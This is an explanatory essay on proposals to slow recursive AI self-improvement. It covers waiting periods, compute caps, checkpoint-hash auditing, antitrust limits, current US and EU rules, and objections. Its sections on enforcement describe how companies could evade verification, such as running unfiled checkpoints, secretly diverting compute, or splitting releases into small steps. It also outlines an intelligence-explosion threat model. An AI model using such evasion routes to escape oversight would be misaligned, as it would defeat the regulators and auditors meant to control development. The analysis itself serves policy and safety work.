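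Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in order: companies accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone. On the third step, Amodei welcomes White House efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments that share news of accidents might find it easier to discuss limits later, though the hotline itself doesn't slow development.

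Parekh's November essay proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

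The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen it substantially. Companies could still sell the new model during the wait if it met the other rules, so the limit would cost them much less than a ban on releases.

Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer. He prefers a cap on computing power for AI research to the capability thresholds. Thresholds require officials to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about that. A waiting period requires less judgement because it is easy to check whether a company has waited long enough. But someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many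 small improvements.

Jeremy Howard's proposal, which Willison quotes, would restrict only the developer with the top-ranked model. That developer would agree not to use the model for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard made the proposal in June, after Anthropic had announced hidden limits on how well its Claude Fable 5 model would help users build frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and withdrew them after an outcry from researchers. Howard is mainly concerned about the power of a leading developer that keeps its best research tool to itself.

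Under Howard's rule, other companies could still advance the frontier by using the leader's model, although he argues that it would stop advancing "by definition". Suppose the leader is three months ahead but has to use its previous model, and so works at 80% of the speed of a follower using the new one. The follower would catch up in 15 months, or in less than four if work with the new model were five times as fast as with the old one. The companies would then take turns leading, and the rule would slow each one only while it led.

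### Who gains under each rule

Suppose the leader finishes a model on day 0 and a follower reaches the same level by itself on day 90. The table shows when each could use a model of that level for capabilities research.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| 60-day wait for each company's new models | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days |
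| 60-day wait only for models that advance the industry's frontier | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days |
| Top-developer rule | When a better model exists | Day 0, using the leader's model | None |

The kind of waiting period depends on a few words in the law, which could compare a new model with the company's own previous model or with the best model from any company. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could mean either. A follower would gain 60 days from the industry-wide comparison, so lawyers for every company in the race will presumably notice the difference.

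A smaller lead isn't obviously safer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so a rule that brings the companies level could leave them all less room for caution. But Howard's rule also removes much of the reward that companies race for. It might also give a leader a reason to keep its best model out of the rankings. A wait that applies equally to every company preserves both the leader's room for caution and its profits.

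### What inspectors would have to check

To enforce a pause, inspectors would have to verify that nobody is training a large model. A cap on research computing requires them to know what chips are being used for, and a waiting period requires them to know which models companies use internally. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) lists similar technical foundations for a pause: outside assessments of AI progress, of how far companies have automated their research, and of how they divide their computing power.

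The waiting period is the easiest to turn into a procedure. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers save checkpoints, or versions of a model during training, and file a hash of each one with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and it reveals nothing useful about how the model works. For a fixed number of days after filing, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific emergency.

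This design closes a gap in Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, which starts only when training ends and so might not cover unfinished versions. Under annawang's rule, the company can keep training a checkpoint during the wait but can't put it to work. She decided against blocking further training, partly because a block would lead companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

A hash proves only that a company filed a particular model. The company could run a checkpoint it never filed, so the auditor also needs a way to see what is running on the company's computers. Slight retraining also changes the hash completely, though it may hardly change the model. If every new hash started a new two-month wait, a company would have to wait even after fixing a minor fault. Exempting near-copies would avoid this, but someone would have to define what counts as a near-copy.

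Computing caps are harder to police. Suppose a company is allowed to use 15% of its computing power for capabilities research and secretly diverts another 5% that should be serving customers. Its computing power for research grows by a third, but the data centre uses about as much electricity as before and looks the same from outside. To detect the change, inspectors would need reliable records of individual jobs.

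Limits on missiles were easier to verify than limits on AI development would be. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. A missile has one purpose and stays destroyed, but a developer can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a successor model within a day. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and warns that a company that secretly continues while others pause could gain the lead. It also notes that verification regimes like the missile treaty's took decades to build.

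The comparison somewhat understates how easily the largest training runs could be verified, because they need enormous data centres with visible power connections and chips that only a few companies make. It is about right for the research between those runs, which consists of many smaller experiments that could be spread over ordinary cloud computers. A verified ban on big training runs is therefore more realistic than one on automated research, but it would slow progress less.

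### Why competitors can't simply agree

A private agreement between rivals to slow down could break competition law. America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between the biggest sellers to delay better products closely resembles one. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement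 restrained technical progress rather than prices, which is close to what a pact between AI companies would do.

Companies have more freedom to write common safety standards, particularly if the standards don't limit output and anyone can adopt them. They may also lobby together for a law. If Congress imposed a 60-day wait, each company would be obeying the statute and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. Informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't give them the same protection, because officials can't exempt companies from the Sherman Act by approving of what they do. The legal risk is a reason to prefer legislation, but it is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not slow down. Antitrust law doesn't prevent any company from waiting on its own.

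### What the rules require in December 2026

Current rules mostly oblige developers to disclose things. Hardly any of them give an official the power to delay internal research.

| Measure | Main duties or commitments | Limit on the pace of internal research |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
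| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Indirect at most, through access to the EU market |
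| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight, all voluntary | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks, still to be negotiated | None so far |

SB 53 does cover some activity inside the company, since large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company that follows its published framework can use a new model for capabilities research the day the model is finished. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. Audits make disclosures more reliable, but a yearly audit could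 miss several generations of models if self-improvement is fast.

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that feared losing the European market might delay a model, but these powers are better suited to regulating products than research. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers a company's internal testing.

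Even the duty to report incidents is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not disclosed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Regulators can't use an incident as a reason to intervene if they don't know about it.

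The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers both training and deployment, but it is voluntary. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Donald Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

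Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei described it as "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Both descriptions fit the text. The accord doesn't address pace, but if a law created a waiting period, the accord's auditors and board committees could later check whether companies observed it.

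*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and cannot force its members to comply, so a compact would probably begin as another set of principles.

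### What governments could add

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a fuller range of options. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure.

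The paper proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Anthropic already reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If every company had to publish that number, calculated the same way, a government could see a self-improvement loop speeding up months before the effects showed in products. The paper also suggests that companies report how they decide to widen a model's internal use.

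Options for slowing the process include making safety measures a condition of further development and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Governments could arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs. They could also require some automated research to run on computers with no internet connection, and require independent evaluation before internal deployment. America's nuclear regulator already keeps resident inspectors at power stations.

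Chan and colleagues stress that governments have to prepare these tools in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. If developers' generation time falls to two weeks, about 26 generations could go by in the year Congress might take to pass a waiting period. A law passed now could take effect only when companies crossed a reported threshold, and would impose almost no burden if they never did.

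Much of what governments would need to set a common pace does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, observes that OpenAI specified federal pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that its plan needs. Pre-emption would remove state rules at once, but the federal replacement might take years to work. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed. That would at least avoid a period with neither state nor federal rules. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the federal law.

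### Objections and replies

Richard Socher of Recursive objects that a common pace would keep the leader in front. Compliance costs can also add to the leader's advantage. A $50 million programme of audits and evaluations would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue, but it would cost Recursive almost 8% of the $650 million it raised.

Exempting companies far from the frontier only partly answers this objection, because the rules would apply to a challenger just as it was about to catch up. Requiring a wait only for models that surpass the industry's best would help more, and a government could pay for the audits. These changes wouldn't make the rule neutral, but the present arrangement isn't neutral either, since a leader with an exclusive research tool can use it to extend its lead. It seems better to judge a rule by how much danger it prevents, and then correct for the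 advantage it gives, than to reject every rule the leader likes.

One objection to the rule is that American companies would obey it while Chinese companies carried on. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would use up one-third to two-thirds of the American lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing frontier development in the US would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Amodei also favors tighter export controls on chips to preserve the American lead.

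These replies are good enough for a delay of a few months, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires. That is why he considers an agreement with China necessary, while Amodei treats it as desirable. The two parts of Amodei's plan also conflict. A country that expects the United States to use a slowdown to stay ahead has little reason to accept inspectors, and export controls encourage it to build a chip industry that outsiders can't monitor. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspection, but that would give up the advantage that makes a slowdown feel safe to Americans.

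Delay also means that some people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 3.5 million deaths. That is a terrible loss, but it is about 0.04% of the world's population, so on a simple count of lives the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. It is uncertain whether developers would use the time to reduce the risk at all.

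In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause could lead to a much longer delay, because progress depends on a surge of investment and investors might not come back for a long time if the momentum broke. This is a serious worry about a full stop, given that Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion. It applies much less to a waiting period during which companies could keep selling their products. A predictable rule might even reassure investors who fear that an accident will lead to a sudden ban.

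The power to slow companies down could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government hold back every developer except a favourite. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models shows that the concern is plausible. Amodei therefore wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process rather than secret judgement calls. Lifland accepts that such a power has huge problems, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

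A fixed waiting period leaves less room for abuse than a power to approve each model, because it applies the same number of days to everyone. But the agency could still abuse its discretion to lengthen the period. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring any extension to apply to all covered companies and expire unless renewed, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons.
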